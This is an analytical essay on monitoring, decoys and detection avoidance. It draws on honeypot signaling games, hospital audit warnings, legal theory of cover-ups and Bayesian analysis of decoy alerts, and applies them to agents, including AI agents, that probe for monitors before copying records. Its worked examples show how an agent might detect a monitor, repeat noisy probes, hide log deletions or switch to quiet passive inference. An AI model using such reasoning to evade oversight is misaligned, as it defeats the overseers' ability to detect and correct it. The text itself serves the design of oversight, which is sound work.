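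A better detector also changes how the defender presents its machines. In *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017), Pawlick and colleagues find that the defender can still present all machines alike when honeypots are very common or very rare. When the share of honeypots falls in a middle range, a good detector leaves no equilibrium in which the defender does so. For these cases, they derive equilibria in which the defender randomizes, so its messages only partly reveal what the machines are. They also find that a high rate of true alarms encourages more honesty than a low rate of false ones, and that the attacker does best when the detector's two error rates are equal.

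The defender sometimes gains when the attacker acquires a detector. One possible reason is that false alarms make the attacker spare some real machines. In the first example, if 30 percent of the machines are honeypots, an intruder without a detector attacks blind, and every real machine is a possible target. With the 80 percent detector, it leaves one real machine in five alone. If half the machines are honeypots, the same detector hurts the defender, because without it the intruder would have stayed away. Pawlick and Zhu report a similar pattern in their case study, where the defender gains when about 60 to 70 percent of systems are real and loses when only half are.

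*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) explains that in these games, the evidence arrives with a fixed probability that neither player controls. The detector is therefore closer to passive inference than to a probe, and the defender has nothing to penalize. Pawlick and Zhu adapted their game from a model in which the attacker could choose to test a system first, replacing that choice with the detector.

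### Warnings and the audits behind them

An overseer can also reveal some of its monitoring on purpose. Hospitals record who opens which patient file, but they can investigate only a few suspicious cases. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, employees who try to open a celebrity's file see a warning and must give a reason to proceed. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies when such warnings work better than silent auditing.

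In their model, the hospital commits in advance to probabilities for warnings and audits, and a would-be snooper knows them. When an access looks suspicious, perhaps because the employee and the patient share a last name, the system may warn the employee that the hospital could investigate. A warned employee can quit or proceed, while an unwarned employee gets the file automatically. When the day ends, the hospital audits as many of the suspicious accesses as its budget allows.

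Yan and colleagues' payoffs for the shared last name show how a warning helps. A snooping employee gains 400 if the hospital doesn't audit the access and loses 2,000 if it does. If the hospital can audit 10 percent of these accesses and does so silently, the employee's expected gain is 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160, so the employee always opens the file.

Now suppose the hospital warns employees 60 percent of the time and audits one in six of the warned accesses, which uses the same number of audits if everyone proceeds. A warned employee expects 5/6 × 400 − 1/6 × 2,000 = 0 from continuing and has no reason to do so. Only unwarned employees complete the violation, so violations fall by 60 percent. However, an employee still expects 0.4 × 400 = +160 from trying, so the warnings don't make it less attractive to start an attempt.

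If the hospital audited fewer than one in six of the warned accesses, the employee would gain by ignoring the warning. If it could audit more than one in six of all these accesses, auditing without warnings would be enough to deter the employee.

Warnings also deter innocent users. In the Vanderbilt data, users abandoned 18.6 percent of the accesses that triggered a warning. The hospital had about 197 shared-name alerts a day, so warning 60 percent of these users would lead to about 22 abandoned requests a day. The hospital gains 100 by auditing a violation and loses 400 by missing one. With these payoffs, warnings reduce its expected loss per attempted violation from 350 to 160. If each abandoned request lowers the hospital's payoff by more than about 9, the abandoned requests outweigh that reduction and the hospital does better to switch the warnings off.

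Yan and colleagues tested their method on records of 10.75 million accesses over 56 working days. The accesses triggered about 460 alerts a day, of seven types. Compared with silent auditing, warnings improved the hospital's expected payoff by 16 percent when it could audit 30 alerts a day and by 77 percent when it could audit 70. These figures assume that an abandoned request does little harm. When abandoned requests did more harm and more of the budget was held in reserve, the gain at 30 audits shrank to 3 percent. The study used real access records but a hypothetical attacker, who was assumed to be perfectly rational.

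### Zero-sum payoffs and a known share of decoys

Píbil and colleagues assume that one side's gain equals the other's loss. They acknowledge that this may not always be true, but use the assumption because it makes the game faster to solve and guarantees the defender a minimum result against any opponent, even an irrational one. In *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games*, Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019) call the assumption unrealistic in a related model and replace it. They also drop the assumption that the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants.

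Zero-sum payoffs are especially misleading for penalties. In a zero-sum model, a penalty that lowers the attacker's payoff by 4 must raise the defender's by 4. A real defender may gain nothing from the penalty itself and may have to pay for an investigation. The model also has no innocent users, so its payoffs leave out the harm from penalizing one of them.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) finds three kinds of equilibrium, depending on the share of decoys. Píbil and colleagues let the attacker know the number of honeypots and describe this as a worst case for the defender. That makes sense if the goal is to divert attacks, but if the goal is deterrence, the attacker's knowledge may help the defender. As with the monitoring rate, deterrence depends on what the intruder believes the share to be. In the first example, an intruder that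 believes only 20 percent of machines are honeypots attacks without testing first, even if the true share is 60 percent. Researchers have therefore tested what people do when told about decoys.

### Treating a probe as evidence

In most of these models, a probe uses up resources. Píbil and colleagues limit the number of probes, and in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization* an attacker spends time probing a machine to find out whether it is a decoy. A probe does not lead the defender to suspect the machine's visitor in either model.

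In Durkota, Lisý and colleagues' *Game-Theoretic Algorithms for Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graphs*, contact with a honeypot has a larger consequence, because it immediately exposes the attacker and ends the attack. This is closer to a penalty for probing, since the attacker loses whatever it could still have gained. However, the defender does not have to judge whether a visitor is guilty.

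Of these models, Yan and colleagues' comes closest to treating a probe as evidence. When the hospital concentrates its audits on warned accesses, an employee who receives no warning is safe. The employee could therefore request a file, quit if a warning appears, and try again until none does. Yan and colleagues argue that quitting "essentially" reveals the attacker's identity. The hospital cannot punish the employee yet, because no violation has occurred, but it keeps 1 or 5 percent of its audit budget for investigating repeated attempts. If the employee returns on a later day and gets in without a warning, the hospital audits that access at the higher rate it uses for warned accesses.

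This response makes a probe a reason to look more closely at the employee. But innocent users also quit, and the hospital in the model never calculates how likely it is that someone who quits is guilty. None of these models includes all three of a detectable probe, innocent people who may set off the same alarm, and an overseer that revises its suspicion accordingly.

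## What happens when avoiding detection is itself punished

People who break the law shred documents, coach witnesses and lie to investigators, and the law punishes some of this as perjury or obstruction of justice. Legal scholars and economists have long studied such *detection avoidance*, the effort a violator makes to lower the chance of being caught. An agent's probe can serve the same purpose, and this literature offers the most developed theory of what penalties for probing might do and when they would lead agents to substitute other behavior.

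### Heavier fines and more hiding

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine large fines with a small chance of detection. A 1 percent chance of a $1,000,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $10,000, but requires fewer investigators. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, qualified this argument by letting offenders spend money on lowering their chance of detection. An offender would pay up to $100 to lower that chance by one percentage point if the fine is $10,000, and up to $10,000 if it is $1,000,000. Large fines can therefore lead people who still offend to waste more on hiding, so the best fine may be smaller than the largest possible one.

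The same thing happens in the company's example, but only if the agent would violate even without a probe. If the agent values the customer records at 100, is monitored on 40 percent of days and loses 40 for violating on a monitored day, its expected payoff without a probe is 60 − 16 = 44. A perfect probe lets it violate only on unmonitored days, which raises the expected payoff to 60, so the probe is worth 16. If the company raises the loss to 100, the probe is worth 40. Once the loss passes 150, the agent no longer violates without a probe, and the probe is worth 60 however large the loss becomes.

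### The cover-up of the cover-up

In *Detection Avoidance*, the law professor Sanchirico (2006) asked whether the state can solve this problem by also punishing the hiding. He wrote after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, when Congress and prosecutors were toughening penalties for obstruction.

His *detection avoidance principle* is that a penalty discourages an activity but also encourages the people who still engage in it to hide it better. The principle also applies when the penalized activity is itself a way of hiding something. A longer sentence for fraud gives fraudsters more reason to shred documents, and a penalty for shredding reduces shredding but gives those who still shred more reason to destroy the evidence of it. If the state punishes that too, it creates a reason for another layer of concealment.

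Sanchirico calls hiding a violation *first-order* avoidance, and hiding that concealment *second-order* avoidance. The rapper Lil' Kim, for example, lied to a grand jury and then lied at her perjury trial about having lied. The bank Morgan Stanley withheld emails that a court had ordered it to produce, and then withheld documents about the withholding. These cases show that people cover up cover-ups, but not that penalties for the first cover-up caused the second, since a second lie also helps keep the first one believed.

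A penalty for shredding documents gives violators a reason to hide their shredding, but it also leads them to shred less, which reduces the need for this second-order avoidance. The regress is therefore not inevitable. Sanchirico accepts that either effect may be larger. He argues only that a penalty for shredding undermines itself in a way that a penalty for, say, robbery does not.

An agent that looks for a way to identify decoys before it opens any suspicious file is engaging in second-order avoidance, because it is trying to keep the company from noticing its probe. The agent may instead drop the probe and use a different source of information. Sanchirico distinguishes this kind of substitution from his regress and leaves switches between methods of avoidance out of his analysis.

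### Equal, rising and falling penalties

One possible way out of the regress is to punish every order of avoidance at once. Sanchirico first supposes that the fine is the same for all orders and that the state raises it from $400,000 to $1,000,000. A violator can spend $1,000 on second-order avoidance, which lowers the chance of a fine for first-order avoidance by two percentage points but raises the chance of a fine for second-order avoidance by one point.

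Before the increase, a percentage point is worth $4,000, so the violator gains $8,000 − $4,000 − $1,000 = $3,000. Afterwards, a point is worth $10,000 and the gain is $9,000, so the heavier fine makes second-order avoidance more attractive. This result depends on the two-to-one ratio, but Sanchirico argues that some advantage of this kind is likely, because a violator would not pay for hiding that increased its overall chance of a fine.

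Fines that rise with each order could fix this in theory. If the fine for second-order avoidance rises to $1,000,000 while the first stays at $400,000, second-order avoidance becomes less attractive, but third-order avoidance becomes more attractive. The third fine might then have to be $1,600,000, and the fourth higher still. To apply this schedule, a court would have to tell the orders apart, and violators would have a strong incentive to present higher-order avoidance as lower-order. A company would have the same difficulty, because it could seldom tell from its logs whether an agent opened a file to learn about the monitor or to learn whether the file was a decoy.

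Sanchirico finds that, in practice, penalties tend to fall with each further layer of obstruction. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, obstruction carried about 18 months in prison for a defendant with no criminal record. Obstructing the obstruction case added about six months, and any further obstruction added nothing. A violator therefore had more to gain from hiding the first obstruction than to lose by trying.

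Courts and investigators can also punish avoidance by making punishment for the underlying wrong more likely. When Morgan Stanley kept withholding documents, the court told the jury to accept that the bank had aided a fraud. Sanchirico calls such penalties *piggyback sanctions* and argues that they have the same weakness as falling penalties. Suppose the fine for shredding is $500,000, and the state punishes an attempt to hide the shredding by raising the chance of that fine from 50 to 90 percent. The attempt then adds $200,000 to the violator's expected fine, which is less than the fine it was meant to escape.

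The hospital used this kind of penalty when it reserved part of its audit budget for employees who quit at a warning. Such a penalty can still deter violations if the agent does not know that the overseer has detected its probe. Suppose the company responds to a detected probe only by silently switching the monitor on, and the decoys catch the agent's perfect probe with probability *c*. The agent copies the records after finding the monitor off, but with probability *c* the monitor is now on. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × (10 − 50*c*) = 6 − 30*c*, which is negative once the decoys catch more than 20 percent of probes. For this to deter the agent, it has to know about the policy and be unable to probe again before it acts.

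### A costlier violation with more hiding

A penalty for avoiding detection can deter the violation even if it doesn't reduce avoidance. Suppose an agent faces a penalty of 100 if the company finds out that it copied the records. If the agent hides nothing, the company finds out half the time. The agent can spend 5 to delete the log entries, which lowers the chance to 20 percent, and another 8 to hide the deletion. The company then introduces a penalty of 60 for deleting logs. It detects 40 percent of open deletions and 10 percent of hidden ones.

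| What the agent does after copying the records | Spending on avoidance | Total expected cost before the new penalty | Total expected cost after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Deletes the log entries | 5 | 25 | 49 |
| Deletes them and hides the deletion | 13 | 33 | 39 |

Before the new penalty, the agent's best plan for copying the records is to delete the entries without hiding the deletion. Under the penalty, it does better to hide the deletion too, which raises its spending on avoidance from 5 to 13. But copying is now worthwhile only if the agent values the records at more than 39, up from 25. An agent that values them at 30 no longer copies them, while one that values them at 45 still does and hides more than before.

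As long as the agent either copies the records or doesn't, the new penalty cannot lower the total cost of the violation. Every plan costs at least as much as it did before, so the cheapest plan does too. Sanchirico uses the *envelope theorem*, a result from calculus, to show how much a small penalty raises that cost. A violator that has chosen its avoidance well hides up to the point where one more dollar of hiding saves exactly one dollar of expected punishment. Small changes from that point gain it almost nothing, so it bears nearly all of a small new expected penalty. If the penalty for deletion were 5 instead of 60, for example, the agent would not change its plan, and its total cost would rise by the full expected penalty of 2.

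A penalty for deletion also can't raise the agent's loss from the violation above 50, because the agent can always hide nothing and accept that loss. Similarly, a penalty for probing can't reduce the agent's payoff below what it would get by acting without probing, so this penalty can deter the agent that values the records at 10 but never the one that values them at 100.

### Avoidance that no penalty can reach

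*(Non)Regulable avoidance and the perils of punishment* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2008) weakens the case for punishing avoidance. It covers offenders who have several ways to avoid punishment, some of which the law cannot punish, such as taking care never to create incriminating evidence or fighting the case hard in court. Nussim and Tabbach conclude that deterring the punishable kinds of avoidance does not necessarily reduce avoidance or improve deterrence of the crime itself. It might even be better to leave some punishable avoidance alone, or to subsidize it.

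In the log example, suppose the agent can also copy the records in a way that creates little evidence. This method costs 6 and leaves the company a 22 percent chance of finding out, for a total cost of 28. While deletion goes unpunished, the agent prefers it, because its total cost is only 25. When the company introduces the penalty of 60, the agent switches to the other method. The total cost of the violation then rises by 3 instead of 14, and spending on avoidance rises from 5 to 6. Making the penalty for deletion heavier has no further effect. If the unpunishable method had a total cost below 25 from the start, the penalty would have had no effect.

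This result differs from Sanchirico's because it rests on a different assumption about which avoidance methods are available. Sanchirico's violator hides the violation and then hides the hiding, and a penalty can in principle apply at each step. Nussim and Tabbach's offender can switch to a method that no penalty covers. The two results are compatible when the offender only chooses whether to violate. Sanchirico's reasoning implies that punishing avoidance cannot make the violation more attractive, but the punishment can fail to add any deterrence if the offender has an unpunishable alternative.

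Punishing avoidance can increase violations if the agent also chooses how much to violate. Nussim and Tabbach (2009) study this choice in *Deterrence and avoidance*, where offenders can replace some of their crime with legal activity. Tabbach and Nussim find in *Controlling Avoidance* that punishing avoidance after the fact may increase both avoidance and crime.

Suppose the agent gains 20 from copying a small batch of records and 35 from copying a large one. If it deletes the logs, effort and expected punishment reduce the gain by 5 for the small batch and 25 for the large one. If it uses the method that creates little evidence, they reduce the gain by 12 and 22. The agent does best by copying the small batch and deleting the logs, for a net gain of 15. A penalty for deleting logs then lowers that net gain by 4, to 11. The agent now does best by copying the large batch with the low-evidence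 method, for a net gain of 13. The agent ends up worse off than before the penalty, but it copies more records.

Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find a related effect in a model of price-fixing, although the heavier penalty there is for the offense itself. A higher fine leads companies to spend more on avoiding detection and can lead them to overcharge customers by more. This happens in the model only where the authorities also run a leniency program, which reduces the fine for a company that confesses.

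An agent that tests for a monitor can be punished for loud probes but not for passive inference. In the earlier numerical case, doubling the penalty for probing made the agent switch from a quiet probe to passive inference, which lowered its payoff by only 0.2.

Nussim and Tabbach's suggestion of leaving some avoidance unpunished also has a counterpart in monitoring agents. If penalizing easily detected probes would only lead agents to infer whether they are monitored in ways the overseer can't detect, the overseer might tolerate those probes because they reveal which agents are testing. This makes sense only if the overseer uses that information.

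Even when every method of avoiding detection is punishable, equal penalties favor the methods that are harder to detect. In *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, Raskolnikov argues that when tactics carry the same legal penalty, many taxpayers choose those that are harder for the government to find. He proposes a self-adjusting penalty, equal to a fraction of the legitimate amount on the same line of the tax return. If the fraction were 10 percent, a false deduction hidden among $50,000 of real ones would bring a penalty of $5,000, and one hidden among $2,000 would bring $200.

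A company could set a heavier penalty for a probe hidden among many ordinary file reads. But a person who reads many files for work is more likely to open a decoy by accident. The company would then impose its heaviest penalties in the cases where it had the least reason to be sure that the person was probing.

### When severe penalties look better again

Two later papers limit Malik's case against the largest possible fines. *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) assumes that avoidance and official detection efforts are *strategic complements*, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. If offenders' avoidance also responds more to how often the state punishes than to how severely, the largest possible fine is always best. For a company, this would be a reason to raise the penalty for violations instead of monitoring more often.

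Whether this reasoning applies to probing depends on the agent. If the company raises monitoring from 40 to 60 percent of days, the value of a perfect probe rises from 16 to 24 for the agent that would otherwise act without knowing whether it was monitored, but falls from 6 to 4 for the agent that would otherwise be deterred. Langlais also finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes, so arrest counts can be misleading in the same way as counts of decoy alerts.

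Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, points out that avoidance costs offenders as well as society. The money an offender spends on hiding also discourages the crime, and it may replace a punishment that costs society more, such as prison. Tabbach concludes that the law should sometimes encourage this spending. The law can still punish avoidance, but in a way that discourages it as little as possible. He also finds that Malik's argument against maximal sanctions holds only if all punishment is by fine. If all punishment is imprisonment, the maximum sentence is best even when offenders can avoid it.

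The company's equivalent is to make probing laborious. An agent that must spend 6 to find out whether the monitor is running gains nothing from the violation, and the company doesn't have to pay for an investigation. The benefit is smaller if the agent is an employee probing during paid hours or an AI program running on the company's computers, because the company then pays for part of the probing.

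### Making avoidance work less well

Sanchirico would keep penalties for avoidance but rely more on designing investigations and trials so that each dollar spent on avoidance does less to lower the chance of punishment. Suppose the penalty for a violation is $1,000,000, and spending $11,000 on hiding it lowers the chance of detection by ten percentage points. The violator saves $100,000 in expected punishment and is $89,000 better off after paying for the hiding. If a change in procedure reduces the effect of that spending to one percentage point, the hiding is no longer worthwhile, and the violation costs the violator $89,000 more. The change also creates no new reason to conceal the hiding, because it adds no penalty for it.

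Making avoidance harder is not enough, since violators may respond by trying harder. For example, investigators might question one more witness, whose honest answers would add ten percentage points to the chance of a $100,000 penalty, raising the expected penalty by $10,000. If $5,000 of coaching can cancel that effect, the extra witness gives the violator a new way to profit from avoidance. The procedure also has to make coaching less effective.

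Existing procedure does this partly by exploiting the limits of memory. Witnesses answer from memory and usually don't see the questions in advance, while the questioner can use notes and follow up on answers that seem weak. It also exploits distrust between accomplices. Prosecutors offer plea deals and immunity to people who testify, so anyone who helps with a cover-up becomes a possible witness. Sanchirico concedes that these methods cost public money and that officials can abuse them.

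Tabbach and Nussim likewise favor measures that do not depend on catching avoidance afterwards. They find that regulating avoidance in advance, for instance by taxing it, reduces both avoidance and crime where feasible. A tax on radar detectors would be one example. Similarly, a company could require approval before anyone reads the logging settings, although employees with honest reasons would also have to wait.

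The closest equivalent to Sanchirico's approach is to make tests for the monitor less accurate. The company can randomly decide again whether to monitor after a probe, or make its systems respond the same way whether or not the monitor is running. In the earlier example, deterring an agent that used a quiet probe required a penalty above 76. The company could instead keep the original penalty of 40 and reduce the probe's accuracy from 90 percent to below about 82 percent. Hiding the monitor's effects may also make passive inference less accurate, which a penalty for probing cannot do.

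His warning about merely making avoidance harder also applies. If the company reduces the probe's accuracy to 80 percent, an agent that probes once has an expected payoff of −0.4. But suppose the agent probes again whenever the first result indicates that the monitor is off, and violates only if the second result agrees. If the two results are independent, its expected payoff is about +0.1, even after the penalties for both probes. The company has then increased probing without stopping the violations. It can prevent this by making a second probe repeat any error in the first, so that it adds no information.

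### A probe comes before the violation

In law, people usually hide a violation after committing it. A probe comes before the violation, when the agent can still decide against it, and this affects how much the agent will spend on avoidance. An agent that has copied the records without checking for the monitor faces an expected loss of 0.4 × 40 = 16, and would spend up to 16 to erase the evidence with certainty. Before copying anything, an agent that values the records at 10 would spend at most 6 on a perfect probe. If each test requires another to make it safe, the total soon exceeds 6 and the agent does better to give up. Sanchirico's regress is therefore likely to end sooner with probes than with cover-ups.

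Shredding documents does not undo the fraud, but a probe can prevent a violation, because an agent that finds the monitor on leaves the records alone that day. With a perfect probe, the agent that values the records at 100 violates on 60 percent of days. If the expected penalty for probing exceeds 16, it stops probing and violates every day, because violating without knowing whether the monitor is on is still worth more to it than leaving the records alone. The company then catches the violations on monitored days, where before it caught none, but the agent attempts more of them. Whether the company is better off depends on whether the monitor stops the copying or only records it.

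Timing also matters for punishment. Sanchirico concentrates on people who have already committed the underlying violation. He notes that innocent people may also try to avoid wrongful punishment, but expects them to put less effort into it. When a company catches a probe, no violation may have happened yet, and none may ever follow. The person who opened the fake logging file could be a thief checking for the monitor, a thief who has just decided to give up, or an administrator looking for the real settings.

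## How much a detected probe proves

To estimate the chance that the agent who opened the fake logging file is a thief, the company needs to know what share of its agents are thieves and how often thieves and innocent agents each open such a file.

Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is guilty, meaning that it plans to copy the customer records. The company detects probes by 60 percent of guilty agents before they act, but 0.2 percent of innocent agents do something that looks the same. Among 100,000 agents, the company flags 60 guilty ones and about 200 innocent ones, so only about 23 percent of the flagged agents are guilty.

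*Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same figure. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 999. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is from a guilty agent than from an innocent one, here 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300. Multiplying the two gives odds of 300 to 999, or a 23 percent probability of guilt, up from 0.1 percent before the probe. The probe is therefore strong evidence, but a company that punished every agent it detected probing would punish more than three innocent agents for each guilty one.

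How strongly a touched decoy indicates guilt depends most on how often innocent agents touch it. Among 100 guilty agents and about 100,000 innocent ones, a decoy that 60 percent of guilty agents touch catches 60 of them. If only 0.001 percent of innocent agents touch it, that adds one innocent agent, and 98 percent of the agents that touched it are guilty. If 5 percent of innocent agents touch it, that adds about 5,000, and only about 1 percent of the agents that touched it are guilty.

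These shares also depend on how long the company watches. If 0.2 percent of innocent agents set off an alert each month, and they are different agents each month, about 2.4 percent will have set one off within a year. Guilty agents may probe only once, shortly before they act. If so, about 2.5 percent of the agents with one alert in the past year would be guilty.

### Rare violations and frequent alarms

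People often judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the detected event is. Psychologists call this the *base-rate fallacy*, and Axelsson (2000) worked out its consequences for intrusion detection. In his hypothetical office, a few dozen computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so only 20 of the million records come from an intrusion.

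Even if the detector flags all 20 of those records, two thirds of its alarms will be real only if it flags no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. With false alarms at 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent reduces the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 percent.

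Axelsson chose these figures as plausible assumptions. He also argued that staff would soon ignore a detector whose alarms were false half the time, but his evidence came from control rooms in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested this with intrusion alarms.

A decoy avoids much of this problem because nearly all ordinary activity leaves it untouched. But a low false-alarm rate per action can still be a high rate per agent. An employee who opens 500 files a day for 250 days opens 125,000 files a year. At one false alarm per 100,000 files, this employee would set off more than one a year on average.

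### When agents know about the penalty

In the example so far, guilty agents expected no penalty for probing. Suppose the company announces one, and the share of guilty agents that probe loudly falls from 60 to 3 percent while innocent agents probe as often as before. The likelihood ratio falls from 300 to 15, and the probability that a detected agent is guilty falls from 23 to about 1.5 percent. The company then penalizes about 67 innocent agents for each guilty one.

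| Innocent agents that set off the alarm | Chance of guilt if 60% of guilty agents set it off | Chance of guilt if 3% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 98% | 75% |
| 0.2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |

A decoy that innocent agents almost never touch keeps much of its value as evidence of guilt. But if 5 percent of innocent agents touch it, a touch lowers the probability of guilt below the original 0.1 percent, because guilty agents now avoid the decoy more carefully than innocent ones do.

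The penalty also makes the absence of an alert harder to interpret. Before the penalty, an agent that set off no alert for probing had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being guilty, compared with 1 in 1,000 for agents in general. Afterwards, the chance is about 1 in 1,030 if the agents that stopped probing still plan to copy the records, but remains about 1 in 2,500 if they have given up. The company can't tell which is true from its alerts, because they are the same in both cases.

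Innocent agents may change their behavior too. An administrator who hears about the penalty might ask permission before looking for the logging settings. If such caution cut the rate for innocent agents from 0.2 to 0.01 percent, the likelihood ratio would return to 300, and 23 percent of detected probes would again come from guilty agents. The company can encourage such caution by giving people an easy way to ask what it monitors.

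### Innocent reasons to look

A programmer may search for logging software that is slowing a machine down. Security staff check that the monitor works, and outside testers look for it because the company has hired them to behave like intruders. An employee may want to know whether the company reads private messages, or may just be curious.

An AI agent may also explore because its job requires it. SC Media's *AI agents are already exploring your network*, an opinion column by a security engineer, discusses agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI programs to tools and data. These agents list the available tools and try them without asking a person first. An agent doing authorized work can send the same requests as one mapping what it could steal. The column reports that in early deployments, scanners and AI clients used decoy tools within minutes, while no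 legitimate workflow did. It gives no counts, and it acknowledges that a single contact could come from a misconfigured client.

### False alarms in practice

In *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection*, Han, Kheir and Balzarotti measured false alarms on a working website where 13 research projects shared documents. They added decoys that normal visitors would not notice, such as hidden form fields, extra cookies and fake page addresses. Over seven months, 258 employees logged in and none set off an alert. The public part of the site produced four alerts, all from one network address that was scanning for vulnerabilities and that other sites had reported for abuse.

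Zero false alarms among 258 people doesn't mean the false-alarm rate is zero. If 1.2 percent of innocent users touched a decoy over such a period, a group of this size would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms. At that rate, and with 60 percent of guilty agents touching a decoy, only about 5 percent of those who touched one in the company's example would be guilty. A touch could therefore be either strong or weak evidence of guilt. The result also comes from people using a website, and a developer repairing the site would have more reason to inspect its hidden fields.

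Han and colleagues then put similar decoys into a *capture-the-flag exercise*, a contest in which participants break into a system built for the purpose. The 150 participants had eight hours to attack an online shop, and 84 of them touched at least one decoy. Only 25 found a real vulnerability, and 9 of these (36 percent) never touched a decoy. Among participants who touched no decoy, 14 percent found a vulnerability, compared with 19 percent of those who touched at least one. Touching no decoy was therefore weak evidence that a participant had not broken in, even though nobody had a reason to be stealthy. Han and colleagues expect real attackers to be more cautious and to touch fewer decoys.

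Decoy documents on personal computers produced many more false alarms. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012), 52 computer science students planted decoys among their own files, choosing the names and locations themselves. Groups of 13 planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys each. In about a week, the groups touched their own decoys 2, 6, 9 and 24 times, respectively.

Ben Salem concludes that interference grows faster than the number of decoys. That conclusion depends heavily on one student, who made 9 of the 24 touches in the last group. But more than half of that group touched at least one decoy. A touch would therefore less than double the odds of guilt, even if every thief touched a decoy, as all 40 people who played thieves in her second experiment did.

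Defenders who use many decoys or monitor many people need very low error rates. Slides from Allure Security Technology, which licensed patents on this approach, describe a detector that combines decoy touches with a profile of each user's activity. It had a 95 percent chance of catching a malicious session within 15 minutes, with one false alarm per 40-hour working week. If that is the rate for each computer, a company with 1,000 employees would receive 1,000 false alarms a week. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants two million honeytokens in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. If innocent contact set off one in 10,000 of them each week, there would be 200 false alerts a week.

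### Decoys that innocent people leave alone

How much a touched decoy proves depends heavily on where the decoy sits. In Ben Salem's two experiments, 28 mock thieves touched the decoy in one location where no student had touched theirs. In at least four other locations, students touched the decoys but no thieves did. Accidental touches were common in folders that people use constantly, such as the downloads folder, and in the music folder, which media players scan for new songs. A company would have to retest the best locations on other people, since some locations may have done well by chance.

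The decoy should also be easy for innocent people to recognize. One student who knew nobody called Sylvia named a file "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf", so he would know it was fake, while a thief might find it interesting. This works on a personal computer, but in a shared folder the company would have to tell every employee which files are fake, including any who plan to steal. A recognizable name also doesn't help with software, because a media player opens a decoy whatever its name.

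An alert that someone used the bait is usually better evidence than an alert that someone read it. According to Ben Salem, opening a decoy is enough to indicate bad intent when an outsider is using a stolen account, because that person has no legitimate reason to open any document. An insider may have permission to open sensitive files, so only taking the information out or using it points to bad intent. In the company's folder, an employee may open the file containing the payroll password to see what it is, but has much less reason to try the password.

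The same applies to bait for agents looking for oversight. A debugging programmer and an employee worried about privacy would both read the fake logging settings, but fewer such people would try a fake switch that turned logging off. The SC Media column proposes a similar sequence for AI agents, in which contact with a decoy tool marks exploration and later contact with a planted credential confirms intent. Its claim that taking both steps "has one explanation" goes too far, because a legitimate AI client trying every way to finish its task can take both baits.

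### Eight touches by one person

Several alerts from the same agent are often weaker evidence than they seem, because whatever led an innocent agent to the first decoy may also lead it to the second. If two alerts were independent evidence, the likelihood ratio of 300 would apply twice, and the second alert would raise the probability of guilt from 23 to 99 percent. But suppose half of the innocent agents that set off one alert set off another, compared with 60 percent of the guilty ones. The second alert then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the probability to 26 percent.

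In Ben Salem's study, one student made eight of the nine touches in the downloads folder. An investigator who treated these as eight separate signs of guilt would be almost certain that the student was a thief, but the student most likely just used the folder a lot.

The number of touches can still be useful evidence if innocent people seldom touch many decoys. Ben Salem gave three groups of ten people a malicious, benign or neutral reason for using a coworker's computer with 30 decoys on it. The malicious group touched nine decoys on average, and the other two groups touched almost none. But a backup program or an AI agent told to explore could touch all 30. The company learns more from a second kind of evidence that the same innocent habit would not produce, such as a large transfer of data at night.

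Even different kinds of evidence may overlap. Ben Salem's main detector looked for unusual file searches and had a false-alarm rate of 1.12 percent. Checking its alarms against decoy touches lowered the rate only to 0.77 percent, possibly because an innocent person who searches widely is also more likely to come across a decoy.

### Whether the bait creates the conduct

A decoy may also tempt somebody who would otherwise have done nothing wrong. American federal law recognizes a defense of *entrapment* for people whom the government induced to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. An employee penalized for opening a planted file could make a similar complaint.

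Ordinary people take bait. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around a university campus, and people opened files on 135 of them. Of those who agreed to a survey, 68 percent said they had wanted to find the owner and 18 percent said they had been curious. People opened files on 29 percent of the drives with a return address and 45 percent of the unlabeled ones, which supports the first explanation, although the difference could be due to chance. However, nearly half first opened holiday photos, even though a file labeled as the owner's résumé was the obvious place to look for a name.

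Opening a lost drive is careless, but far from theft. If 45 percent of innocent people take the bait, taking it multiplies the odds of guilt by at most 2.2, even if every guilty person takes it too. Very tempting bait can therefore produce weak evidence as well as being unfair. A decoy can be unfair even when the evidence is good. A password left in plain view might attract only people willing to steal, including some who would never have looked for an opportunity. The company would then be right that they tried to steal, but it might have caused the attempt.

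Planting decoys in a random selection of folders and leaving the rest without them would help the company find out whether decoys prompt attempts that would not otherwise happen. If attempts to steal genuine records were equally common in both groups of folders, the decoys would have prompted the extra attempts made on them. The company can reduce this risk by making decoys no more attractive and no easier to reach than the real objects around them. It should also avoid inviting agents to touch them. An AI agent that follows a link to a fake dashboard in its own instruction file has done what it was told, so the touch is little evidence of its intentions.

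### Review before punishment

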